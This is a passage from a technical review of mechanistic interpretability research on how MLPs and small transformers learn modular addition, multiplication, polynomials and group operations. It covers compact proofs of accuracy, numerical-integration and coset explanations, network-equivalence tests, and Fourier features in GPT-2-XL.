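A description can fit every network because the networks are alike or because it is so loose that it would fit any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved an extreme version of the second case. Under reasonable assumptions, one can map any neural network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Such a mapping is uninformative without assumptions about how the network encodes information.

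The simple-neuron model does make such assumptions, and some networks that add correctly would fail it. For example, neither the lookup network nor the exact ReLU solution with straight-line weights consists of single waves. We therefore learn something about what training produces when trained networks pass the replacement test.

The approximate Chinese Remainder algorithm is less useful for explaining any one network. It does not specify whether a neuron's two phases are equal, whether attention or ReLU forms the products, or which pairs get a weak logit. Models A and B differ on at least the last of these, yet the algorithm describes both. McCracken and colleagues intend this generality, and compare it to the way one algorithm can be programmed with different data structures. Predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong would still require the details that the algorithm leaves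 out.

The template is too narrow in one respect. One-hidden-layer MLPs with one-hot inputs, the networks for which Gromov wrote the formula, learn all the frequencies, while the template specifies a logarithmic number of them.

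## Proved bounds and tests of equivalence

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a description of a network explains by using it to prove a bound on the network's accuracy. Running a small network on every input also proves how accurate it is, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof because it shows which calculations can be skipped. The proof must use the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so gaps in the explanation loosen the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method measures an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the efficiency of the proof.

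Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 one-layer transformers that have no MLPs and pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on every sequence took about 2⁴⁷ operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that treated the network's parts separately took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3%. Proofs that used more of the explanation took about 2²¹ operations, but guaranteed 70% at best. The main obstacle was the small unexplained remainder in each part, because the guarantee has to hold even if these remainders combine in the worst possible way.

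Yip and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on that study, then analyzed the ReLU neurons of constant-attention transformers that add modulo 59. Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues had established what these neurons compute by evaluating them on every pair of inputs, but by the standard of compact proofs, this method leaves the MLP unexplained.

### Neurons as rectangles

Yip and colleagues' main network has 512 neurons and four key frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). In most neurons, one frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the preactivation and more than 98% in the output weights. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase.

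Take all the neurons of one frequency, and again write θ for 2πk/p. Their preactivations share the factor cos(θ(a − b)/2). Apart from the size of this factor, neuron i adds the following to the logit for c:

wᵢ · ReLU(±cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(θc + 2φᵢ)

The sign is that of the shared factor, so it is the same for all these neurons. For a given a, b and c, the neurons differ only in their phase φᵢ and weight wᵢ. Each one therefore works like a rectangle under a single curve, with its height set by the curve at φᵢ and its width by wᵢ. Adding up the neurons approximates the area under the curve, which is a standard way to calculate an integral numerically. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, the sum becomes

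∫ ReLU(cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(θc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(θ(a + b − c))

with φ running once around the circle. To derive this, write x for θ(a + b)/2 + φ and D for θ(a + b − c). The second cosine becomes cos(2x − D), or cos 2x · cos D + sin 2x · sin D. The sine term integrates to zero because ReLU(cos x) is symmetric around x = 0. In the other term, cos D comes out of the integral, and the integral of cos x · cos 2x over the half circle where cos x is positive is ⅔. The minus sign gives the same result.

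Up to a constant, this integral is the average that follows from Gromov's formula with ReLU and equal input phases, so an MLP formula applies directly inside a transformer. An earlier version of the work, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, calls the network an "MLP-only" transformer. Yip and colleagues object that Gromov showed only that trained weights have roughly one frequency per neuron. Gromov also checked the phase rule, but did not prove how closely a trained network follows the formula.

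### How evenly the phases are spread

The sum is close to the integral only if the rectangles cover the circle properly. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons, and a standard deviation of 0.049. Yip and colleagues call this roughly uniform, but the spacing is only slightly more regular than chance, because gaps between randomly drawn phases would have a standard deviation about equal to their mean.

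The error at frequency 12 is about 5% of the integral's average size, much smaller than the roughly 30% that 116 random phases with equal weights would typically give. Training has evidently adjusted the phases and weights so that the neurons' errors cancel. This resembles the balanced phases in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, which cancel noise without having to be equally spaced.

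### The error bound

To bound the error without running the network on every pair, Yip and colleagues worked from the phases and weights:

1. Split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 half integrates to zero and is linear, so separate tables for a and b can describe it. Only the |x|/2 half needs the integral.
2. Sort the neurons by phase and lay their rectangles side by side around the circle.
3. The curve under the integral is never steeper than 2. At any point in a rectangle, its height is therefore wrong by at most twice the distance from that point to φᵢ. Add up these worst cases.
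4. Add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phase.

None of these steps involves a, b or c, so one calculation covers every input and every candidate answer. The curve also repeats every half turn, so overlaying the two halves of the circle gives narrower rectangles.

The bound saves a lot of computation. Multiplying by one of the MLP's weight matrices for all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications, while the number of steps in the bound grows only with 512 + 59. This step count covers only the integration. Yip and colleagues leave it to future work to find a description of the whole transformer that can be checked with as little computation.

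| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from running every case | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the integral's average size. Replacing the integral with zero would give 100%, so any bound below that is informative. These bounds are still at least ten times the actual errors, partly because many rectangles are not centred on their neuron's phase. If the 116 neurons at frequency 12 were evenly spaced and centred, the same method would give about 10%. The method also ignores cancellation between neighbouring rectangles, which Yip and colleagues did not know how to calculate efficiently.

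Splitting ReLU is essential, because applying the method to the whole function gave a bound for frequency 12 that was worse than replacing the integral with zero, and the bounds for the other three frequencies were only slightly better.

The bounds do not prove that the network adds correctly. If all four waves have the same height and a = b, where the Pizza's logits are strongest, the correct answer leads by about 2.1 times the height of one wave. But the four bounds together allow an error of up to 2.8 times that height in the difference between two logits. The bounds also leave out the bias, the direct paths and the weaker frequencies. Yip and colleagues already knew that the network answers every pair correctly, and used the bounds to test their explanation.

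The split also shows that the integral explains only the |x|/2 half of the network. On its own, this half produces logits that fit the Pizza formula with an R² of 0.99. The x/2 half adds a correction that makes the complete logits look more like a Clock.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, each neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights. In another 27, the two frequencies differed in fewer than ten neurons. Yip and colleagues calculated error bounds for the 100 networks, covering 358 combinations of network and frequency. The actual errors were small in 82% of these combinations, for which the median bound was 47% of the integral's average size. The explanation therefore holds for most of the networks, but the other 51 have no bounds.

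### What constant attention contributes

When attention is constant and a and b share an embedding table, each neuron has the same phase for a and b. The factor that depends on a − b can therefore be moved outside the ReLU, and the neurons differ in only one angle.

With independent phases, as in Gromov's MLP, each neuron has two angles, so the integral is over a square instead of a circle. About 116 neurons can cover a circle at intervals of 0.054, but on a square they form a grid of only about 11 by 11, at intervals of nearly 0.6. A worst-case bound would therefore be far looser. The proof in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* covers independent phases, but it is for randomly drawn phases in very wide networks, whereas the bound by Yip and colleagues applies to the weights of one particular trained network.

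*On the geometry and topology of representations* reports nearly equal phases, so the integral may still approximately describe most first-layer neurons when attention is learned. But a proof would have to either explain every change in the attention weights or treat it as an error.

### Writing proofs automatically

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended compact proofs to other operations, and many of the networks for which the proofs failed did not fit the explanation. But researchers had to write each proof by hand.

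*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, is an attempt to remove that bottleneck. A crosscoder is an additional network that describes the activations in several layers with one shared list of features. The paper gives a general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the guarantee was informative for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

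The recipe works best when one feature dominates each neuron. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of a neuron's input on average. A penalty during training raised this share to 80% but also increased the crosscoder's error in reproducing the activations by about 20%. The modular addition networks already have neurons with one dominant frequency, which helps explain why a proof by hand was feasible.

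### Causal abstraction

A proof tests one explanation of one network. To test whether two networks have the same explanation, researchers often start from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory for neural networks. Researchers match each variable in the algorithm with a part of the network. For the algorithm to describe the network correctly, changing that part must have the same effect as changing the variable.

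*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the usual test, an interchange intervention. To test whether part of a network holds the sum of its inputs, one runs the network on 3 and 4 but replaces that part's activations with those from a run on 10 and 20. If that part does hold the sum, the network should answer 30.

The result of an equivalence test depends on which variables the algorithm contains. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove that any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent if one can choose the level of detail freely, because one can always choose an algorithm whose only variables are the input and output. This complements the theorem by Sutter and colleagues about arbitrarily complicated mappings.

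### Comparing networks without interpreting them

Sun and Toneva fix a level of detail and define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all these networks, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity:

1. Make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden activations into another's, in both directions, and keep the worse result as the distance.
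3. Count how often a variant of network 1 is closer to another variant of network 1 than to a variant of network 2. Call this share p₁, and calculate p₂ in the same way for network 2.
4. The congruity is 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If variants of the same network are always closer to each other than to the other network's variants, both shares are 1 and the score is 0. If distance does not help tell the networks apart, both shares are ½ and the score is 1. But the score can also be 1 when the two sets of variants are easy to tell apart. This can happen when network 1's variants are tightly clustered in the middle of network 2's widely scattered ones, so that p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0.

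The first experiment used transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for this task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. The transformers had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. Congruity was high between transformers with the same program, and it averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

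They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia language models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier studies found that the two families solve this task differently. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, though two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected.

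These experiments support the method better than the accompanying theory does. One theorem gives a lower bound on the difference between two interpretations. The bound is the distance between the networks' activations minus three error terms, all divided by a positive number. But a lemma in the appendix shows that this distance never exceeds the sum of the same three terms, so the bound is never above zero and the theorem cannot show that two interpretations differ.

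### Applying the tests to an MLP and a transformer

Sun and Toneva did not test modular addition, but the definitions allow some predictions. Suppose an MLP and a transformer share their frequencies but not their phases. If every neuron in both networks has equal phases for a and b, the particular phases hardly matter, because the integration bound holds as long as they cover the circle well. A linear map can also convert one network's preactivations into the other's, because both depend on the same two coordinates of a disc.

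If the MLP has independent phases for a and b, the tests distinguish it from the transformer, and the proof by Yip and colleagues no longer applies to the MLP. A linear map can flatten the MLP's torus into the transformer's disc, but none can recover the torus from the disc. Congruity uses the worse of these two directions, so the score would probably be low. An interchange test could still match both networks to an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the sum, but it could not match both to one that also requires the midpoint of a and b.

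Congruity is probably too strict for this task. Two transformers of the same design usually learn different frequencies, and waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over all input pairs, so no linear map can turn one into the other. The variants in step 1 keep the original frequencies, so the score could be near zero for two networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, uses a comparison that does not require phases to match. The method looks for a small set of directions in a network's activations that are necessary and sufficient for its task. It then fits a linear map that predicts how the activations along these directions change when an input increases by 1. This increase turns a wave of frequency k by 2πk/p, whatever its phase, so the map reveals the frequencies.

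In three two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 53, all the fitted maps became rotations when the networks grokked, but the networks differed in which frequencies they used and how many. With continued weight decay, they gained frequencies until they approached the maximum of 26, while without it they kept only a few. The small number of frequencies in other transformers may therefore depend partly on when training stopped, although Nanda and colleagues' main network still had only five after 40,000 steps with weight decay. Schiffman did not test MLPs on this task.

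Two networks can also have the same logits but different activations. A wide MLP built from Gromov's formula and the lookup network with two neurons per pair both produce a single spike at the correct answer. The integration bound cannot apply to the lookup network because its neurons have no dominant frequency. Congruity could distinguish the two networks because it compares hidden activations. Under causal abstraction, they are equivalent if the algorithm contains only inputs and outputs. If it also contains intermediate steps, whether they are equivalent depends on which steps one includes.

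## Multiplication, polynomials and group operations

If MLPs and one-layer transformers add in the same way, changing the task should affect both in the same way. Multiplication modulo a prime is a good first test because the multiplication table for nonzero numbers is an addition table with the numbers relabelled.

### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

When p = 7, the powers of 3 modulo p are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. The exponent is the number's discrete logarithm.

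| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 can be done by adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, or 3 modulo 6, and 3 is the logarithm of 6. Multiplying directly gives 20, which is also 6 modulo 7. Taking logarithms therefore turns multiplication modulo p into addition modulo p − 1.

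*Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses this to write weights for a squaring MLP. For nonzero numbers, each neuron has the tables

U(a) = cos(2πk · log a/(p − 1) + φ)

V(b) = cos(2πk · log b/(p − 1) + ψ)

W(c) = cos(2πk · log c/(p − 1) + φ + ψ)

This is the periodic solution with discrete logarithms in place of the numbers. Zero has no logarithm, so one extra neuron responds only to zeros and supports only the answer 0. The researchers also trained an MLP with 500 neurons on half of the pairs for p = 97. They reordered its tables by discrete logarithm before calculating the IPR. The IPR rose throughout training, and the finished network had clearly periodic neurons.

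Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the pairs for p = 97. With addition, the embedding had a few strong frequencies. With multiplication, the embedding and the neuron-logit map contained all frequencies about equally, and cosines were stronger than sines. This at first made transformers seem different from one-hidden-layer networks, but Furuta and colleagues had left the numbers in their ordinary order.

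In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* compared the two orders in one network. The network was a transformer with Nanda and colleagues' design and training settings, trained on 3,763 of the 12,544 pairs for multiplication modulo 113, excluding zero. It fitted these training pairs within about 500 steps and generalised between steps 9,000 and 14,000.

| Measurement | Ordinary order | Order of logarithms |
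|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's spectrum (0 = even, 1 = concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Effective number of frequencies in the embedding | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies over five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The ordinary-order figures come from waves that repeat every 112 numbers, slightly short of the correct 113, but a standard result in number theory still supports the conclusion. For p = 7, a wave of frequency 3 in the logarithm takes the values 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and −1 at the numbers 1 to 6. Its ordinary Fourier transform has the same amplitude at all three frequencies and contains only sines. More generally, for any prime p, the cosine and sine of one frequency in the logarithm together spread evenly over all ordinary frequencies. Even frequencies in the logarithm produce only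 cosines, and odd ones produce only sines. A transformer with a few frequencies in the logarithm, most of them even, would look just as Furuta and colleagues described.

Reordering the inputs could be a way of forcing a pattern onto the data if researchers were free to try every order. Here the task fixes the order. The only choice is which number's powers to use, and a different choice merely renames the frequencies. A dense spectrum is thus evidence against a periodic solution only if the basis suits the operation. (*The Discrete-Log Clock* also says that *Grokking Modular Polynomials* used the ordinary basis, but that paper reordered the tables first.)

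Furuta and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the two tasks share an algorithm. They froze all of a trained transformer except its embedding and unembedding, then trained those two on another operation. A transformer trained on addition could then learn multiplication, and one trained on multiplication learned addition faster, but frozen embeddings did not carry over between the two tasks. This makes sense if the middle layers add angles in both cases, since adding angles works the same way whether 96 or 97 numbers lie on the circle. However, failed transfer in this test does not rule out a shared algorithm, because middle layers trained on subtraction could not be reused even for subtraction.

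The multiplication transformer's four frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Only 47 shares no factor with 112, so it alone could identify the answer by itself. Frequency 56 takes only two values, one for even logarithms and one for odd, which separates the squares modulo 113 from the other numbers. As with addition, the transformer used a few frequencies, while the MLP formula uses all of them.

Similar networks for ten primes from 59 to 113 had four to seven key frequencies. About 80% of the networks trained from different random starts for p = 113 showed the mechanism. The study established the shape of the embedding and the frequencies of the neurons, but it did not check the phase rule or measure how much attention and ReLU each contribute to the computation. Its plots of selected neurons show diagonal stripes, which suggest waves in the sum of the logarithms, but it did not fit the preactivations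 to test whether these are simple neurons.

### Numbers without an inverse

If the modulus is not prime, multiplication can lose information. Modulo 15, both 3 · 4 and 3 · 14 give 12, so multiplication by 3 cannot be undone. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (Chen, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied this case in one-layer transformers, mainly with the modulus 165 = 3 · 5 · 11.

Chen and colleagues sorted the numbers by the largest factor that each shares with the modulus. For modulus 6, the classes are {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. Within {2, 4}, the number 4 is the identity, because 4 · 2 = 2 and 4 · 4 = 4, and 2 is its own inverse, because 2 · 2 = 4. Every class has an identity and inverses whenever the modulus has no repeated prime factor. They propose that the transformer first works out the product's class and then uses the waves of that class to find the answer.

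The numbers modulo 165 fall into eight classes. For the 80 numbers that have an inverse, 8 of the 79 available frequencies explained 97.0% of the embedding's variance. One attention head had a block pattern that followed the classes, and the patterns of the other three heads varied within classes. The predicted waves explained 71.2% of the variance in the logits when both inputs had an inverse, and up to 99.4% for other inputs. The highest figure is for a class with only two members, which is easy to fit.

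Chen and colleagues describe this evidence as only correlational and leave reconstructing the neurons to future work. They did not study MLPs. An MLP has no attention heads to sort products into classes, so this task might show a larger difference between the architectures than addition does.

### Longer sums and polynomials

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* also gives weights for sums of S terms with coefficients, such as 2a + 3b + d. It uses the same activation and phase rule as Li and colleagues' theorem for k inputs, but the frequency for an input with coefficient 3 is three times the neuron's output frequency. The required width again grows exponentially with S. An MLP with 5,000 neurons, trained on half of the sums of four numbers modulo 11, grokked and learned periodic weights.

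Coefficients may be harder for a transformer than for an MLP. To compute 2a + b, an MLP neuron needs a wave of frequency 2k for a and one of frequency k for b, which it can get from separate tables. A transformer has to get both waves from one embedding and treat the two positions differently. Furuta and colleagues' transformer needed 50% of the pairs to learn 2a + b from scratch, but only 30% to learn a + b. With a frozen embedding from addition, 30% was also enough for 2a + b, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in learning the embedding. They did not train an MLP on these tasks.

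Power and colleagues had noticed that networks learn some polynomials and fail on others. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* proposes that a network generalises if the polynomial has the form h(f(a) + g(b)), where f, g and h are any functions. The paper tests this with squaring MLPs of 5,000 neurons, trained on half of the pairs for p = 97. It then adds a small term to each polynomial to break this form.

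| Polynomial | Test accuracy | Extra term | Test accuracy with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4a + b²)³ | 100% | + ab | 2.3% |
| (2a + 3b)⁴ | 100% | − a² | 3.9% |
| (5a³ + 2b⁴)² | 100% | − b | 72.3% |

The 72.3% accuracy probably does not mean that the network partly learned the polynomial. Modulo 97, each nonzero cube has three cube roots, so almost every pair has two partners with the same b and the same answer. About three quarters of the held-out pairs have at least one partner in the training half, and the network could have learned the answer from that partner. Modulo 23, no two numbers have the same cube, so pairs have no such partners, and accuracy on the same polynomial was 2.6%.

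The second row shows that training can solve cases the written formula doesn't cover. Gromov's weights require h to be invertible. The fourth power modulo 97 is not invertible, but the trained MLP still got every answer right. A network could do this by adding, in each output table, the waves for all the fourth roots of an answer.

The polynomials that transformers fail to learn are also mostly ones that cannot be written as h(f(a) + g(b)). Trained on 30% of the pairs, Furuta and colleagues' networks learned a² + b², (a + b)³ and ab + a + b, which equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. They did not learn a² + ab + b², a³ + ab or a³ + ab² + b. Furuta and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a polynomial can be factorised, but the form h(f(a) + g(b)) separates the cases better. Two of the polynomials the networks did not learn can be factorised, since a³ + ab is a(a² + b) and, modulo 97, a² +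 ab + b² is (a − 35b)(a − 61b).

The distinction is less clear with more training data. The transformer learned a² + ab + b² when trained on 80% of the pairs and a³ + ab when trained on 90%. For the first polynomial, swapping a and b or changing both signs leaves the answer the same. With 80% of the pairs in the training set, about 99% of the held-out pairs can be turned into a training pair by these changes, so the transformer could succeed without learning a general algorithm.

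Furuta and colleagues found no fraction of training pairs large enough for a transformer to learn the polynomial a³ + ab² + b (also written as n³ + nm² + m). Training on (a + b)³ at the same time raised test accuracy but did not make it perfect. Researchers have not found an MLP that learns a³ + ab² + b from examples either.

Networks can compute some modular polynomials that they fail to learn through training. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* built networks by hand for polynomials with three terms, using one MLP to multiply out each term and another to add the results. These networks were 100% accurate on all six examples, but attempts to train a network on the same examples all failed. Both architectures fail on the same polynomials, but this is only weak evidence that they share a solution, because a table of values with less structure is harder for any learner.

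### Groups and their representations

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For example, the six ways of rearranging three cards form a group. Start with the cards A, B, C. Swapping the first two and then moving the first card to the end gives A, C, B. Doing the same steps in the opposite order gives C, B, A, so order matters, unlike in addition. Addition modulo p also forms a group, equivalent to rotating a circle by multiples of 1/p of a turn. Much of the research on networks that learn group operations uses S₅, the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, which has 14,400 input pairs.

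A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their members. In modular addition, the number a gets the 2 × 2 matrix that rotates by the angle θa, and each frequency gives a separate representation. A simple representation of the rearrangements is the sign, which is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones.

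*A Toy Model of Universality* proposed one algorithm for all finite groups:

1. The embedding turns a and b into their matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The neurons multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. The output weights multiply the result by the inverse of ρ(c) and take the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab.

For rotations the trace is 2 cos(θ(a + b − c)), so Nanda and colleagues' Fourier multiplication is a special case.

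The main test used an MLP trained on S₅, with 128 neurons and separate embeddings for the two inputs. Seven neurons used only the sign representation, 119 used only the four-dimensional standard representation, and two were never active. The two predicted traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the part of the activations that matches ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

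The researchers then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, from four random starts each. These are the average shares of variance that the representations in use explained, for two of the groups:

| Group and network | Embeddings | Output weights | Neurons | Neurons, ρ(ab) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113, MLP | 99.5% | 98.1% | 90.3% | 12.0% |
| Addition modulo 113, transformer | 95.2% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 16.8% |
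| S₅, MLP | 100.0% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 12.1% |
| S₅, transformer | 99.8% | 100.0% | 85.3% | 10.2% |

The architectures are very similar by these measures, except possibly in the last column. By the ReLU expansion given earlier, the wave in a + b makes up about 11% of a simple neuron's variance. The MLPs that add modulo 113 are close to 11%, while the transformers are well above it, perhaps because their attention heads form some of the products. The transformers have no such excess on S₅.

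Transformers also consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs, despite having more parameters. Both had trainable embeddings, so the embedding effect that McCracken and colleagues found cannot explain the difference. Networks with the same architecture and training data learned different sets of representations from different random starts.

### Matrices or cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of MLP on S₅ and S₆ in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign representation.

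They found that neurons detect cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5. Suppose the second rearrangement is applied first and moves object 1 to place m. The product moves object 1 to place 5 exactly when the first rearrangement moves whatever is in place m to place 5. A neuron can check this by addition. One input table gives the second rearrangement a value, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, that depends on where it moves object 1. The other gives the first rearrangement the opposite of the value for the place whose contents it moves to place 5. If the two places are the same, the values cancel and the preactivation is zero.

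ReLU also outputs zero for negative preactivations, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect the remaining mismatches. Both neurons output zero only if the product belongs to the coset, so activity in either one effectively lowers the scores of the answers in that coset. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify every member of S₅.

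Across 128 networks for S₅ and 100 for S₆, over 99.2% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and in most of these the variation within cosets was almost zero. Stander and colleagues then changed the S₅ networks to test the explanation's predictions. Reversing the sign of one input's preactivations reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing the signs for both inputs left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, as expected if the neurons only need to distinguish zero from nonzero.

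Most of the earlier evidence fits both explanations. A table that is constant on cosets also consists of only a few representations, and counting the cosets that ab and c share gives a score that correlates with the trace. But the matrix algorithm does not predict that a neuron's input table will have only a few distinct values.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* explains how both patterns arise. The standard representation of S₅ has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation's matrix permutes them. For S₄, the vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. A neuron's input table records how far one of these vectors points in a fixed direction d after the input's matrix moves it. The table therefore comes from a representation, but it has at most five values and is constant on cosets.

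The circuit contains a neuron for each pair of vectors u and v. Up to a constant factor, their combined logit for c is

−Σ (u · Mv) · ReLU(d · (u − v))

where M is the matrix of a⁻¹cb⁻¹. For the correct answer, M leaves every vector unchanged, so u · Mv is largest when u = v. But then d · (u − v) is zero, and the largest penalty disappears. For certain representations, the researchers proved that the correct answer always gets the highest logit.

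Compact proofs based on this explanation ran three times faster than testing every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S₅ networks. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone, though that does not prove that no such guarantee exists.

The dispute is therefore largely settled for close to half of the MLPs trained on S₅. These networks use both representations and cosets, but their neurons do not carry out a general matrix multiplication. Neither Stander and colleagues nor the later study examined transformers. *A Toy Model of Universality* shows that MLPs and transformers use the same representations, but its measures cannot show whether transformers also use coset circuits.

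The unified account may not carry over unchanged. Its logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which in modular addition is c − a − b, so every input pair has the same margin. The periodic solution with independent phases has this property, but the Pizza does not, because its logits also depend on a − b. Addition modulo a prime also has no useful exact cosets, since its only subgroups are the whole group and zero alone. McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets take their place.

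### Sequences and other recent tests

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, trained both architectures on cyclic groups, permutation groups, and the rotations and reflections of polygons. They looked for general facts about each group in the trained networks rather than reconstructing an algorithm. Their transformers typically had four blocks, so the results apply only indirectly to one-layer transformers.

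Neither architecture seemed to treat the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, as special. No network could reliably combine it with an element missing from the training data. Both architectures showed some sign of commutativity in cyclic groups, but commutativity is easier for the transformer to learn because it uses the same embedding for both inputs, while an MLP receives unrelated codes for (a, b) and (b, a).

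The two architectures also differ in where information about subgroups is available. An MLP's one-hot input already reveals whether both elements being combined belong to a subgroup, though later layers can obscure this, whereas a transformer's "=" position contains no such information until attention brings it there. Kvinge and colleagues could usually detect large subgroups in the hidden layers better than random sets of the same size, but results varied between runs. In transformers trained on S₅, they could not detect the subgroup of even permutations when training converged in 20 to 50 passes through the data, but could when it took more than 100.

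*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends the theory of training to all finite groups, including those in which the order of multiplication matters and a matrix of linked coefficients replaces a single frequency. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) study products of k group elements instead of two. They prove that an MLP with one hidden layer, a polynomial activation and very small starting weights learns one irreducible representation at a time. With one-hot inputs, it learns lower-dimensional representations first. This preference is slight for two inputs and stronger for longer sequences, which may explain why *A Toy Model of Universality* found only a tendency to learn lower-dimensional representations first.

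Their exact solution for adding k numbers modulo p needs (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · (p − 1)/2 neurons. For p = 113 this is 336 neurons for two numbers, 2,240 for four and 64,512 for eight. The exponential growth is unavoidable in general for these activations, but Huang and Li's network, which uses sine activations, adds any number of terms with two neurons.

Depth removes the problem even with squared activations. A recurrent network can combine the members one after another with a fixed number of neurons, and a deeper MLP can combine neighbouring pairs in parallel, so eight members take three layers. Marchetti and colleagues constructed these solutions by hand, and the recurrent networks they trained partly resembled the constructed ones. They discuss transformers only by citing earlier proofs that a number of layers proportional to log k is enough. A one-layer transformer has a single layer of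 neurons, so it cannot work in stages as a deeper network can. On long sequences, any advantage over the one-hidden-layer MLP would therefore have to come from attention.

*Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) trains transformers on an infinite group. The network has to learn standard ways of writing the group's elements as strings of symbols, and no finite table can list all input pairs.

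## Addition in larger and pretrained transformers

Most of the networks described so far learned one operation from a table of answers, but language models learn addition from text, where sums don't wrap around at a fixed modulus. Researchers have still found waves in how these models represent numbers, and several explain the models' addition with ideas from Nanda and colleagues' analysis of a small transformer.

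### Ordinary addition and its modular parts

Ordinary addition is a different task from modular addition but includes it. The last digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10, and the sum modulo 2 shows whether it is odd or even. For 27 + 48 = 75, a wave of period 10 can peak at every number that ends in 5, and a wave of period 100 can peak at 75, 175 and so on. To choose among these numbers, a model also needs something that tracks size, such as a wave with a very long period or a linear function.

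Long sums also need carries, which single-step modular addition doesn't have. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, cites Wen and colleagues' explanation that language models are often off by one on ten-digit sums because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary.

### Short and long waves in GPT-2-XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, on written addition questions with two numbers, each up to 260. Each number up to 520 is a single token, so the model gives its answer in one step. It got 99.74% of held-out questions right.

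Multiplying the output of each attention and MLP layer by the unembedding shows how that layer changes the logits. Some layers favoured all numbers close to the right answer. Others favoured all numbers with the right remainder, such as every even number. The logits had strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long waves or the short ones, with periods of about 10 or less, from the layers' outputs:

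| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

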